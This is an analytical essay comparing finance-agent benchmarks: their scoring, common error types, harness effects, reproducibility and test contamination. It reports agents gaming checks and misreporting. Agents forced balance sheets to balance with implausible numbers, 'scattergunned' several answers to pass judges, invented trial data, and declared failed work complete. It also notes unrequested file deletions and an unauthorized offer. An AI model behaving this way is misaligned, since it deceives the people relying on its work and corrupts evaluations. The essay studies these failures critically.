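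An agent can be consistent without being capable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task, so an agent that always fails would count as perfectly consistent. A low share of tasks passed on every attempt is also hard to interpret by itself. On one type of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents had no task they got right on all three attempts. The study concludes that the failures recur, but an agent that succeeded on two of three attempts at every task would also score zero. The share of tasks passed at least once is needed to distinguish that agent from one that always fails.

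A bank could run an agent three times and keep the best file before sending anything to the client. On BankerToolBench, that would raise GPT-5.4's pass rate from 16% to at most 23%, and someone would have to recognize the best file without a rubric. Models may not be much help with this. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to judge finished workdays without the list of checks, four rejected only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. Those were office tasks, though, and a model might more easily spot a balance sheet that doesn't balance.

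### Strict bars and partial credit

Lau and colleagues argue that strict standards are justified because outputs in highly skilled work "fail all at once". One wrong figure can invalidate a whole deliverable, so an agent that does most of each assignment correctly still can't take over the assignment. They compare this with high-frequency trading, where firms handed the whole process to software only once it was reliable from start to finish.

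If two of the 100 figures in a workbook are wrong and the reviewer doesn't know which, they have to check all 100. So an agent that improves from 95 correct figures to 98 doesn't necessarily save the reviewer any time. The reviewer saves time when the work is reliable enough to spot-check, or when the workbook's own checks show where the errors are.

Partial credit suits a bank that plans to have an analyst finish the work. The bankers thought most of the files would almost certainly cause trouble if sent unchanged, yet they would have built on the files in 69% of cases. For example, a workbook with the right structure and a wrong growth rate is dangerous to send, but an analyst can correct the rate and keep the structure.

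A strict pass mark can hide progress. An agent that improved from 30 to 75 points on every BankerToolBench task would still have a pass rate of zero. This matters to developers who use the scores for training, because a model that always scores zero has nothing to learn from. When Lau and colleagues trained the two small Qwen models, more than half of the attempts scored zero even though partial credit was available.

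In January, Vidgen and colleagues ranked agents by pass rate. Mercor's current leaderboard ranks them by average rubric score and still reports the pass rate, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* puts Gemini 4 Carbon first across the three professions with 84.2%, which is presumably a rubric score. If so, the right comparison is with January's best rubric score of 39.5%, not the 24.0% pass rate that was then the headline figure. The gain is very large either way, but the harness has also changed.

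A benchmark can combine the two approaches. *DeliverBench* gives partial credit with weights of 1 to 10, deducts points for specified failures, and separately checks a set of fatal criteria that carry no points. For a financial model, the fatal criteria might require live formulas, a balance sheet that balances and a main result within an agreed range. Keeping the list short would limit the effect of judging errors. At Gandalf's overall error rate, a perfect file would pass all three of these criteria about 81% of the time, compared with about 25% if there were twenty.

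## What mistakes do the agents make?

In the spring of 2026, agents most often made mistakes while building the deliverable. They could find figures, but they wrote faulty code, pasted in numbers where a banker needs formulas, or gave up when data was missing. By autumn, the strongest agents seemed to make fewer of these errors, and most of their wrong answers came from misreading the request or from poor judgment. The evidence for this shift is incomplete because researchers used different tasks and classified mistakes differently.

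### Finding the first wrong step

A BankerToolBench run can involve up to 539 model calls. To find out where runs went wrong, Lau and colleagues had a language model read each failing run and describe the earliest step at which the agent did something clearly wrong. People then reviewed how these descriptions grouped into categories, before the language model assigned each description to a category. The table shows the results for six of the nine models, as percentages of each model's classified failures.

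| Model | Code and formulas | Reasoning | Retrieval | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 27 | 18 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 16 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 20 | 17 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 14 | 15 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 9 | 17 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 71 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

The first category includes scripts that crash and spreadsheets without working formulas. Reasoning failures are analytical mistakes, such as when GPT-5.4 added $75 million of cost savings to revenue in a merger model instead of subtracting it from expenses. A retrieval failure means the agent stopped trying to get data after hitting an obstacle, and fabrication means it filled a gap with an unsupported figure.

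Problems with code and formulas were the largest category of failures for every model. Many of these failures probably came from code that ran without errors but produced a poor workbook. The category accounts for 64% of GPT-5.2's failures, yet only 2.6% of its tool calls returned an error, and the agents recovered from most such errors.

The mix of failures also depends on the type of assignment. Code and formulas account for 69% of failures in financial modeling but 44% in client and marketing materials. In market analysis, most failures are fabrication (36%) or retrieval (28%), but that category has only three tasks. Averaged over all nine AI models, rubric scores were lowest on capitalization tables (34%), which list who owns a company's shares, and merger models (35%). They were highest on lists of possible buyers or targets (58%).

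Recording only the first clear mistake can leave out other serious ones. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote a 550-line script to make a one-page slide about the video-call company Zoom. The script crashed on a command for coloring table borders that doesn't exist in the software library. GPT-5.4 deleted the line, left the borders unstyled and declared the job finished. The slide scored 11 out of 100. Missing borders can't plausibly account for the 89 lost points, so the slide must have had other faults that the classification doesn't record.

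The method also handles omissions poorly. If an agent never checks whether its balance sheet balances, there may be no single step to mark as wrong. Lau and colleagues don't report how often a person would have picked the same step as the language model. Judging from the percentages, each model had only about 100 failures, so differences of a few points could be chance. The drop in code failures from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is too large to be chance if the labels are right.

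### Three deliverables that went wrong

All three of these cases come from GPT-5.4's work on BankerToolBench.

The first is the merger model of Datadog buying PagerDuty. The banker wanted to compare paying entirely in cash, entirely in stock, or half in each. The agent pasted numbers instead of formulas, although its script defined a function for writing Excel formulas that it never used. The file scored 22 out of 100.

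In the second case, the agent had to build a sheet for tracking a company's dollar bonds. The sheet had to include each bond's spread, which is the extra yield investors demand over government bonds, and a comparison with the bonds of FedEx, Amazon and two other logistics companies. The agent tried to download five filings, and four of the requests failed. Each error message recommended a tool that lists the available filings, which the agent had already used successfully. Instead of using it again, the agent sent the same failing request four more times, gave up, and built the sheet from the one document it had. It then reported the task as complete.

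The third case is a slide comparing competing drugs, including eblasakimab from ASLAN Pharmaceuticals. The request required footnotes citing specific trials and sources. The agent wrote that it wanted a better source for eblasakimab "so I can avoid leaning only on memory". It got the same kind of error message as in the bond case, but this time it followed the advice and tried to list ASLAN's filings. There were none, but it still typed detailed trial results into the slide.

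Lau and colleagues describe these results as fabricated. Some could have come from the model's training data and might be correct, but the agent had no document to support them. A blank cell with a note would have been more useful to the banker because it would have shown what was missing. This file is probably the most dangerous of the three because an invented trial result looks the same as a real one, while anyone who clicks on a cell in the merger model will see that it contains no formula.

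In the first and third cases, the agent appeared to know what good work required. It had prepared a way to write formulas and recognized the risk of relying on memory. But it lacked the persistence to follow through, or the willingness to hand in something incomplete.

### Good research, weak workbooks

Human graders saw a similar contrast in the workbooks that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 built for Kensho's *FrontierFinance*. Both agents were good at extracting information from filings and explaining a company's prospects, but much worse at turning that information into a working financial model. Some formulas combined unrelated quantities, and some projections pointed to the wrong year. Neither agent could correctly build circular calculations, such as the interest in a buyout model.

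Both agents typically wrote the first version of the whole model in a single block of Python, hundreds of lines long. A person using Excel sees the result of each formula as they enter it and can catch a wrong reference immediately. An agent that generates everything at once may not find the mistake until hundreds of other cells depend on it.

Some of the workarounds were strange. Excel's built-in data table recalculates a result for many combinations of inputs. One agent imitated it with about 88 hidden, unlabeled rows in white text. A reviewer would struggle to find those rows, let alone check them.

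In several workbooks, the agent made the balance sheet balance by inserting an implausible number. Krumdick and colleagues had given the agents the rubric, which required the balance sheet to pass a check. In BankerToolBench, where agents don't get the rubric, GPT-5.4 left Raytheon's balance sheet out of balance by $1.8 billion. This mistake is less harmful, because a reader can see from the gap that something is wrong.

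The people who did the same tasks made almost the opposite errors, with sound workbooks and overly simple forecasts.

Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) found in *MBABench* that even products sold for spreadsheet work (ChatGPT Pro and the Excel add-ins from OpenAI and Anthropic) tended to enter values instead of formulas, although the values were usually correct. One Claude agent added up the wrong four quarters when calculating a company's earnings for the past year. The quarters were so similar that its final answers were still right, so a test that compared only the answers would have missed the error.

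In January, the three best agents on APEX-Agents also scored between 4.9 and 7.2 points lower on tasks that required a file than on tasks that required a message.

### Runs that scored nothing

Vidgen and colleagues recorded how each APEX-Agents run ended. This is a cruder measure of failure, but it covers 3,840 runs per agent. The figures, for six of the agents, are percentages of all runs across the three professions.

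| Agent | Passed | Partial credit | Zero | Stopped at 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0 | 32.6 | 40.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0 | 33.5 | 40.8 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4 | 35.1 | 46.4 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 15.2 | 34.3 | 50.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7 | 26.6 | 62.2 | 6.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0 | 19.1 | 47.1 | 29.8 |

Every agent scored zero on at least 40% of its runs, but a zero doesn't necessarily mean the work was worthless. On 92 of the 480 tasks, the rubric has only one criterion, so an agent that misses it scores zero. If Gemini 3 Flash failed those tasks at its average rate, they would account for about 15 of the 40 percentage points in its zero-score rate.

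Kimi K2 Thinking reached the 250-step limit on almost 30% of its runs, usually because it kept repeating actions that weren't working. The stronger agents rarely reached the limit, but they may have had a milder form of the same problem. In 937 cases where the same agent had both passed and failed the same task, Vidgen and colleagues found that the successful runs took about six fewer steps on average. The extra steps in the failed runs may be a symptom of being stuck, so a lower step limit wouldn't necessarily help.

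Destructive mistakes were rare. Agents deleted files, which no task had asked for, in 36 of 30,720 runs.

### Correct calculations on the wrong numbers

The agents that Hahn and colleagues tested in November made mistakes that are harder to spot, because a reviewer could check every formula in the workbook and find nothing wrong. In a DeepFinance lending task, agents correctly calculated how much a company could borrow, but they started from the wrong earnings subtotal. In a task about drug royalties, they correctly applied the payment caps and milestone rules, but to a sales forecast that left out a whole sales channel.

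Hahn and colleagues report that in most tasks, agents found the important evidence but didn't recognize what it meant. When the files showed a finance chief and an analyst disagreeing, the agents made little effort to work out who was right.

The most expensive example is from the Corliss purchase, where the buyer could have saved $1.25 million by choosing a later completion date. The frontier models missed this saving in every attempt, even when the agent had noticed that the buyer could choose the date.

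The agent could work out how one price would be divided among the shareholders, so it could probably have repeated the calculation easily with a different date. It apparently never considered what the right to choose was worth, which was not part of the request.

Hahn and colleagues support these observations with examples but don't count how often each mistake occurred. They also don't list which models they mean by "frontier models". Their examples show what the mistakes look like, but not whether agents lose more points through poor judgment than through, say, broken formulas.

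### From the spring models to the autumn ones

The best count of newer models' mistakes comes from *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, October 2026). The benchmark has 101 tasks in which the agent builds a financial workbook from scratch, and the longest would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. The researchers tested 20 agents, each a model in a particular harness. The best, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. The researchers then looked for what went wrong in every attempt with a wrong answer.

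| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgment | 28% | Comparing profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Error in building the model | 11% | Recording a payroll-tax payment as money coming in |
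| Missing sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product pass 100% |

According to Poeltl and colleagues, the stronger agents made far fewer building errors than the rest but no fewer errors of reading or judgment. For the twelve Claude and GPT agents, the stronger group, misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the wrong attempts, while building and delivery errors caused 13%. For the eight agents running on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models, the figures were 52% and 47%.

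That 13% isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.4's 41% on BankerToolBench, so the two figures don't show that code and formula errors fell by two-thirds in six months. Lau and colleagues looked for the first wrong step in a run, while Poeltl and colleagues looked for the cause of a wrong answer. A workbook full of correct pasted numbers, like those Yen and colleagues found, would count as a formula failure in the first study and wouldn't appear in the second. The MBABench-2.0 tasks also supply the inputs, so agents have little opportunity to abandon a search or invent missing data.

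Some weaker evidence suggests that pasted numbers have become less common. Poeltl and colleagues don't include them among the shortcomings their agents share. They do describe a milder version, in which the formulas work but the timeline is fixed. Anyone who wants to start the forecast a year later, or extend it, has to rebuild part of the workbook by hand.

In the DayMonthYear task, the agent has to forecast a company's accounts for each of 3,653 days, value the company, and answer 130 questions. None of the steps is especially difficult, but an agent that skips one can still get a believable result. For example, Excel's standard function values the cash flows at December 31, 2026, while the task requires the value 201 days later. At a discount rate of 10%, a company worth $80 million on the first date would be worth about $84 million on the second, so an agent that didn't adjust for the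 date would report a plausible figure that is too low.

Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all 130 questions correctly. It failed the task because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and its workbook broke when key inputs changed substantially. Seven other agents misread the same question, which asked for the cash-flow movement in shareholders' paid-in capital ($26.4 million). They gave the total balance ($933.6 million). Kimi K3 built a monthly forecast instead of the daily one.

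*SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new models on identical tasks outside finance, which helps show whether newer models invent less. It gave agents 140 questions about a simulated research group's chat messages, documents and code. Some questions had no answer or rested on a false premise, and agents passed these only if they recognized this and explained why. The table shows the percentage of questions passed. The two GPT models ran in Codex and the two Claude models in Claude Code.

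| Model | Finding information | No answer or false premise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.2 | 21.5 | 37.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.1 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 41.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.8 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

Both companies' models improved most on the questions without a proper answer. This is encouraging for cases like the drug slide, where the right response was to admit that the data was missing. But GPT-6 Astra still failed almost half of these questions. On a quarter of them, it gave a specific answer first and mentioned only at the end that the answer rested on a different premise. Answering honestly in chat is also easier than leaving a gap in a slide that the client expects to be complete.

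The studies suggest that building errors have become less common in the strongest agents. Invention seems to have become less common too, though this is less certain. Misreading and poor judgment remain. The most direct way to check this would be for Lau and colleagues to run GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on their public tasks and classify the failures with the same categories and labeling model.

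### Do agents lack banking knowledge?

Lau and colleagues attribute many technical errors, such as adding cost savings to revenue or applying a price-to-earnings ratio to a loss-making company, to a lack of expertise. Scores did rise when they added banking knowledge and formatting guidance to the requests, but they acknowledge that agents with this extra guidance still broke formulas and contradicted themselves between files.

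Agents can also fail to apply what they know. In one failure described in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test of business spreadsheet work, the agent had to fill in missing cells across a multi-sheet banking model. It retrieved the relevant financial knowledge but couldn't fit it to the way the workbook's cells depended on each other.

Missing knowledge explains even fewer of the autumn models' mistakes. Poeltl and colleagues gave every agent a set of house standards, but misreading was still the most common cause of wrong answers. The agents that confused a balance with a movement in DayMonthYear had built three linked financial statements, so they almost certainly knew the difference. However, some of the errors that Poeltl and colleagues class as poor judgment do look like gaps in knowledge. One is repaying debt only from cash while a committed credit line is unused.

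### Why don't agents catch their own mistakes?

Missing sense checks caused only 2% of the wrong answers in MBABench-2.0, but better checking could prevent more errors than that. The other categories describe where an error began, and a good check might still have caught it before the agent handed in the file.

The agents added checks, but many were useless. In one workbook, GPT-6 Astra set a forecast equal to the average of the past five years and then tested whether it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. Grok 4.6 built a warning light that counted the cells containing the word "FAIL", so it still showed "OK" when a check broke and returned an error code.

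Inspecting the finished file doesn't catch every mistake either. For example, a typed number and a formula can look identical on screen. In *FrontierFinance*, Claude Opus 4.6 often opened its spreadsheets to check them, but graders thought six of its ten workbooks would be quicker to rebuild than to repair.

Checks inside the workbook also can't catch a misread instruction. Suppose an employee earns $6,000 a month and the agent enters that amount twice a month. The salary comes to $144,000 a year instead of $72,000, but the cash flow and the balance sheet use the same wrong figure, so they still agree. To catch the error, the agent has to reread the request or compare the result with something outside the workbook. Li and colleagues saw agents fail to make this kind of wider check. For example, an agent asked for the last meeting between two people might find one in a chat channel, confirm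 it from nearby messages, and miss a later meeting in another channel.

### Do agents run out of room?

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and long assignments can exceed the limit. The harness for APEX-Agents summarizes earlier work when the text reaches 70% of the limit and keeps the last ten messages. A figure from an early file could get lost in the summary, which might explain why two slides show conflicting figures. Lau and colleagues leave this question to future research.

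Running out of space in the context window doesn't seem to have been the main problem, at least for Opus 4.6 in FrontierFinance. It processed 12.9 million input tokens per task over 196 messages. If half of those messages were calls to the model, each call contained about 130,000 tokens on average, well below the model's limit of one million. Models can overlook details long before they reach the limit, so long texts may still have caused trouble. But limited space can't explain the mistake in the bond sheet, where the agent ignored advice in error messages it had just received.

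### Can agents tell what matters?

The explanation that best fits the autumn evidence is that the agents judge poorly what matters. That would explain the wrong earnings subtotal, the missing sales channel and the overlooked completion date. It may also explain why GPT-6.2 Astra made an unauthorized offer of airtime in CoworkerBench, since the contract that ruled out the offer was in the agent's files.

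More reasoning effort raises scores only a little. Poeltl and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code at three levels of effort, and its average score rose from 86.9 at the lowest to 90.1 at the highest. Those scores mostly reflect structure and formatting, and an agent that returned the starting file unchanged would get about 50. The effect on judgment could be larger or smaller than the change in scores.

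"Judgment" can become a label for any mistake without another cause, but researchers could test this explanation with the Corliss task. They could give agents the same files and add one sentence to the request, asking whether the completion date affects the price. If the agents then found the $1.25 million, they would have had the necessary knowledge and arithmetic before and failed only to ask the question. Hahn and colleagues expect something like this, since they write that agents have trouble evaluating better opportunities "unless explicitly told to".

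## Would another laboratory get the same scores?

Another laboratory would probably get BankerToolBench scores within a few points of the published ones if it used the same harness, model settings and judge. Outsiders can't rerun DeepFinance, because Hahn and colleagues link only to a leaderboard and one sample task. Even if the scores repeated exactly, a bank couldn't infer from them how an agent would do on different assignments, where results are much less certain.

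### Repeating the same test

Lau and colleagues ran all 100 BankerToolBench tasks three times with each of nine models. Each model's average score had a standard deviation of only 1 to 2 points across runs, and the models finished in the same order every time. The judge, Gandalf, added little variation. When it graded the same set of files three times, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

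Scores on individual tasks vary much more than the average does, because good and bad runs partly cancel out over 100 tasks. If the runs are independent, a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points in the average implies a standard deviation of 10 to 20 points on a typical task. A banker who gave an agent the same assignment twice could easily get one file that scores 45 and another that scores 65.

Reasoning effort also affects scores, as Barres and colleagues found on CoworkerBench, and companies name its levels differently. In DeepFinance, most models ran at "max", but Grok 4.7 ran at "xhigh" and Gemini 4 Argon at "high", and these labels may not mean similar amounts of reasoning. To repeat the test, another laboratory would need to know each model's effort setting as well as its name.

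### Changing the harness

Lau and colleagues ran two models in three open-source harnesses. Goose doesn't report costs.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6: score | Minutes per task | Cost per task | GPT-5.2: score | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 53.2 | 11.7 | $2.00 | 56.1 | 16.3 | $1.10 |
| OpenHands | 53.0 | 11.7 | $2.60 | 54.5 | 29.5 | $2.32 |
| Goose | 52.9 | 14.8 | – | 56.7 | 17.1 | – |

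The harness changed Opus 4.6's score by at most 0.3 points and GPT-5.2's by at most 2.2, little more than the variation between runs. It had a much larger effect on time and cost. GPT-5.2 took 81% longer in OpenHands than in OpenCode, cost more than twice as much and scored slightly lower. In OpenHands, it tended to write very long scripts and spend most of its time debugging them. In Goose, it made over 130 tool calls in one 50-minute run, including repeated searches for the share prices of delisted companies.

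A two-point difference can change the ranking of models with close scores. GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 1.5 points with the OpenHands harness and by 3.8 with Goose. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were only 0.4 points apart in the main results, so a different harness could plausibly have reversed their order.

Lau and colleagues didn't test Claude Code, Codex or any harness built for finance, so their result is weak evidence about DeepFinance. In DeepFinance, Hahn and colleagues ran Claude models in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex, and Gemini and Muse models in OpenCode, which neither Google nor Meta makes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top six places, and some of their lead could come from harnesses that their developers built for them. But a developer's own harness isn't enough by itself for a high score, since Grok 4.7, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max also ran in their makers' harnesses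 and scored between 30% and 35%.

Hahn and colleagues' approach makes sense for a bank choosing a product, because the bank would use the model and harness together, but it is less suitable for comparing the models themselves. Running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode as well would show how much the harness contributes.

Barres and colleagues have some evidence that the harness can affect scores a lot. They ran CoworkerBench on Devin, a commercial software agent with its own harness. Using Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, Devin passed 35.0% of tasks on a single run. The same model passed 47.0% in the benchmark's standard harness, but at its highest tested effort, so the harness may not explain the whole gap.

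### Why more runs can't replace more tasks

Hahn and colleagues ran each agent ten times on each of their 21 tasks. These 210 runs per agent make the scores on those tasks fairly precise, but they can't show whether the tasks happen to suit a particular agent.

Suppose an agent's long-run average differs between tasks with a standard deviation of B points, and its score varies between runs of the same task with a standard deviation of W points. With n tasks and k runs of each, the 95% margin around the average is roughly:

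Margin = 1.96 × √(B²/n + W²/(n × k))

Adding tasks shrinks both the first term, which comes from the choice of tasks, and the second, which comes from variation between runs, while repeating each task more times shrinks only the second. The first term disappears if another laboratory reruns the same tasks.

The table assumes B = 20, roughly the value implied by DeepFinance's published interval for GPT-6 Astra, and W = 15, the middle of the range implied by BankerToolBench.

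| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Margin for the same tasks | Margin for similar new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 21 | ±6.4 | ±10.7 |
| 21 | 10 | 210 | ±2.0 | ±8.8 |
| 21 | 100 | 2,100 | ±0.6 | ±8.6 |
| 25 | 10 | 250 | ±1.9 | ±8.1 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | ±1.7 | ±4.3 |
| 210 | 1 | 210 | ±2.0 | ±3.4 |

On these assumptions, a second laboratory that repeated DeepFinance exactly would probably get within three points of GPT-6 Astra's 57.6%. If it wrote 21 new tasks of the same kind, the score could easily differ by ten points. Running each task a hundred times instead of ten would barely narrow the margin of ±8.8, while running 210 different tasks once each would cut it to ±3.4. But experts take a long time to write each task, whereas another run costs a few dollars.

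The 25 tasks in Kensho's FrontierFinance cover five kinds of assignment, so they may provide less information than 25 unrelated tasks would. In the extreme case, where an agent did equally well on every task of the same kind, they would provide no more information than five tasks would.

Larger benchmarks have the same problem when only their banking tasks are considered. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* reports a score of 73.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 on APEX-Agents, with a margin of ±4.9 points. The current version has 240 tasks across three professions, only 80 of them in banking. If scores on the banking tasks vary about as much as scores on the others, the margin for banking alone is √3 times as wide, or about ±8.5 points, which is almost as wide as DeepFinance's.

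### A new test under the same name

Mercor had already changed the harness for APEX-Agents when it released a revised benchmark in September. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that models had been raising their scores by "scattergunning", or giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. Each criterion checked only whether the right answer was present. A banker valuing a company normally has to choose between the mean and the median of its peers, but an agent could use both and pass if either number was right.

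Bennett and colleagues removed or withheld the scores of models that did this, then changed the tasks, the judge and the agents' instructions.

| | January version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, all professions | 480 | 240 |
| Banking tasks | 160 | 80 |
| Banking tasks that require a file | 17% | 25% |
| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash, with specially tuned instructions |
| Several answers where one is right | Could pass | Fails the criterion |

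They also added clues to the files so that each task has one right answer, and they now tell the agents in the instructions that such information may be in messages. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 15%. Kimi K3 did much better when it searched, so a small change to the instructions could raise its score without any change to the model.

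The new judge lowered some older models' pass rates by more than 20% compared with a judge that ignored scattergunning. It also rejected correct work more often, with the rate rising from 5.3% to 8.0%. Bennett and colleagues accepted this because the new judge caught many more of the hedged answers. That seems reasonable, but a laboratory using the old judge would publish different results.

Two of Mercor's pages give different limits on the number of steps an agent can take per task. The dataset page for Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* gives a default limit of 250. Mercor's instructions on Harbor Hub, a site for sharing agent tests, are also titled *APEX-Agents 1.1* (2026) but give a limit of 100, which they say matches the leaderboard runs. Both pages warn that results may not be comparable if the agent is run differently. A laboratory that followed the dataset page could therefore give its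 agent two and a half times as many steps as Mercor did.

The revision also makes it harder to compare current scores with January's. The newsletter's 68.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 matches that model's pass rate on version 1.1, so its 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon is probably a pass rate too. If so, it should be compared with January's best pass rate, 24.0%, rather than the best rubric score. The rise is so large that the revision probably doesn't explain all of it, but nobody can say how many points came from better models. Running one of the January models on version 1.1 would give a much better estimate.

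### Websites change and models disappear

OSWorld, a test of whether agents can operate a computer, includes tasks that depend on live websites. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes to those websites' layouts, addresses and functions after OSWorld's release broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its section on the Chrome browser. As a result, one agent's measured success rate on that section was 28 points too low. The paper's checklist for benchmark makers therefore recommends freezing the environment at release.

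BankerToolBench and APEX-Agents follow this advice, while DeepFinance and FrontierFinance let agents search the web. A later run of FrontierFinance's Electronic Arts task, for example, could produce different scores. The request includes a rule for estimating the company's last quarter because the results weren't out yet. If the company has since published them, an agent might find and use the real figures, and could lose points under the rubric even though its information was better.

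Old market data can change too. After a two-for-one stock split, for example, data providers usually halve all earlier share prices. An agent that looked up a 2024 price before the split would get a different number from one that looked it up afterwards. Lau and colleagues avoid this by storing the data that was available on each task's date.

Even when the files are frozen, scores can shift because newer models are trained on later data. A model trained in 2026 may have a company's 2025 results in its training data, even if the task asks for a forecast from before they came out. Its forecast could then look better than an older model's for reasons unrelated to financial skill.

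Companies also withdraw models. When Seshadri and colleagues tested simulated customers for a study published in January, they considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, as the original benchmark had, but Anthropic had retired it. BankerToolBench's judge runs on a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, and once Google withdraws it, laboratories will have to use another model. CoworkerBench is safer because Barres and colleagues chose an open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as both the judge and the coworkers, so anyone who keeps a copy can run the same model in five years.

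### What outsiders can rerun

| | BankerToolBench | APEX-Agents 1.1 | CoworkerBench | DeepFinance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tasks | 100 | 240 | 100 | One sample |
| Files for the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No full set |
| Grading criteria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nine, from the sample task |
| Reference answers | For some tasks | For all tasks | – | Main figures for the sample |
| Code to run the test | Yes | Yes | Yes | None linked |
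| Judge | Public software, Google's model | Grader included | Open model | Details not published |

Lau and colleagues assessed their own benchmark, BankerToolBench, against Zhu and colleagues' checklist and concluded that it met every relevant item. This is a good result, because none of the ten well-known benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined met all of the checklist's reporting standards. Others can check most of the self-assessment using the public code and tasks.

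DeepFinance is the hardest of the four to check. Without the other 20 data rooms and rubrics, outsiders can't look for faulty reference answers or test whether a different judge would change the ranking. Hahn and colleagues publish the version number of every harness, which would help another laboratory copy their setup if it had the tasks.

### Training on public tasks

The argument for keeping tasks private is that developers may train on public ones, either deliberately or by accident when they collect data from the web. Lau and colleagues ask developers not to train on BankerToolBench, and Mercor forbids training on APEX-Agents 1.1 in its terms, but neither can check what a company trains on. Mercor also states on its leaderboard page that the full task set "stays private so that models can't be trained on it", although its dataset page offers 240 tasks with reference answers. The statement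 could still be true if Mercor has more tasks that it hasn't released.

Developers can prepare for the test without having access to it. On the same leaderboard page, Mercor offers to license more than 50,000 tasks from the network of experts that built its benchmarks. In September, Mercor (2026) published a step-by-step guide to training agents for APEX-Agents. The guide ends with a 397-billion-parameter model and a check on whether the gains generalize.

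Lau and colleagues needed only modest computing time to train two small Qwen models on BankerToolBench tasks. Collecting 1,600 attempts took about 35 hours for the smaller model and 177 hours for the larger one on a machine with eight H100 chips. The training itself took less than six hours. The models gained about ten points on unseen tasks, but that figure is uncertain because they tried only one way of dividing the tasks between training and testing. Lau and colleagues saw no sign that the models were exploiting the judge, Gandalf, but couldn't rule it out because Gandalf passes some work that should fail.

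Lau and colleagues have also written many private tasks by the same process. A model that does much better on the public tasks than on these has probably memorized some of the answers. The private tasks are less useful for detecting a model that has learned what earns points on the rubrics, because their rubrics were produced the same way and presumably share templates with the public ones. To detect that, the researchers would need bankers' blind ratings or a test built by someone else.

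A large gap between public and private scores can also have an innocent explanation. Mercor compares models on Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, and on its own extended version of that set.

| Model | Public benchmark | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85.4% | 45.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 84.6% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.5% | 47.5% |

All three models lose between 36 and 40 points. They may all have trained on the public tasks, or Mercor's tasks may be harder. Testing models released before the public benchmark would help separate the two explanations. If these older models lost about as many points as the new ones, harder tasks would be the likely cause.

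For banking, the best compromise is probably to publish a representative set of tasks with everything needed to grade them, and have an independent group run new models on a private set. Outsiders could check the method on the public tasks, and developers couldn't train on the private ones. The private set would need replacing from time to time, since testing models through an outside service may send the tasks to the company that runs the service.

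### When a language model plays the customer

Some tests, such as Bank-World and CoworkerBench, include simulated people who respond to the agent, and which model plays them can change the score. BankerToolBench, DeepFinance and APEX-Agents have no such simulated people.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) measured this on τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests. They used GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer.

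| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The agent scored almost nine points higher when Sonnet 4.5 played the customer than when Sonnet 3.7 did. Seshadri and colleagues can't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or had been trained on the public tasks. Contamination can therefore affect a score even when the agent was never trained on the test.

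They also had people play the customer on 18 of the tasks, chosen evenly from six levels of difficulty. The agent's average success rate across those levels was 50% with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2% with American participants. The averages are close because larger differences in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had failed every time with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

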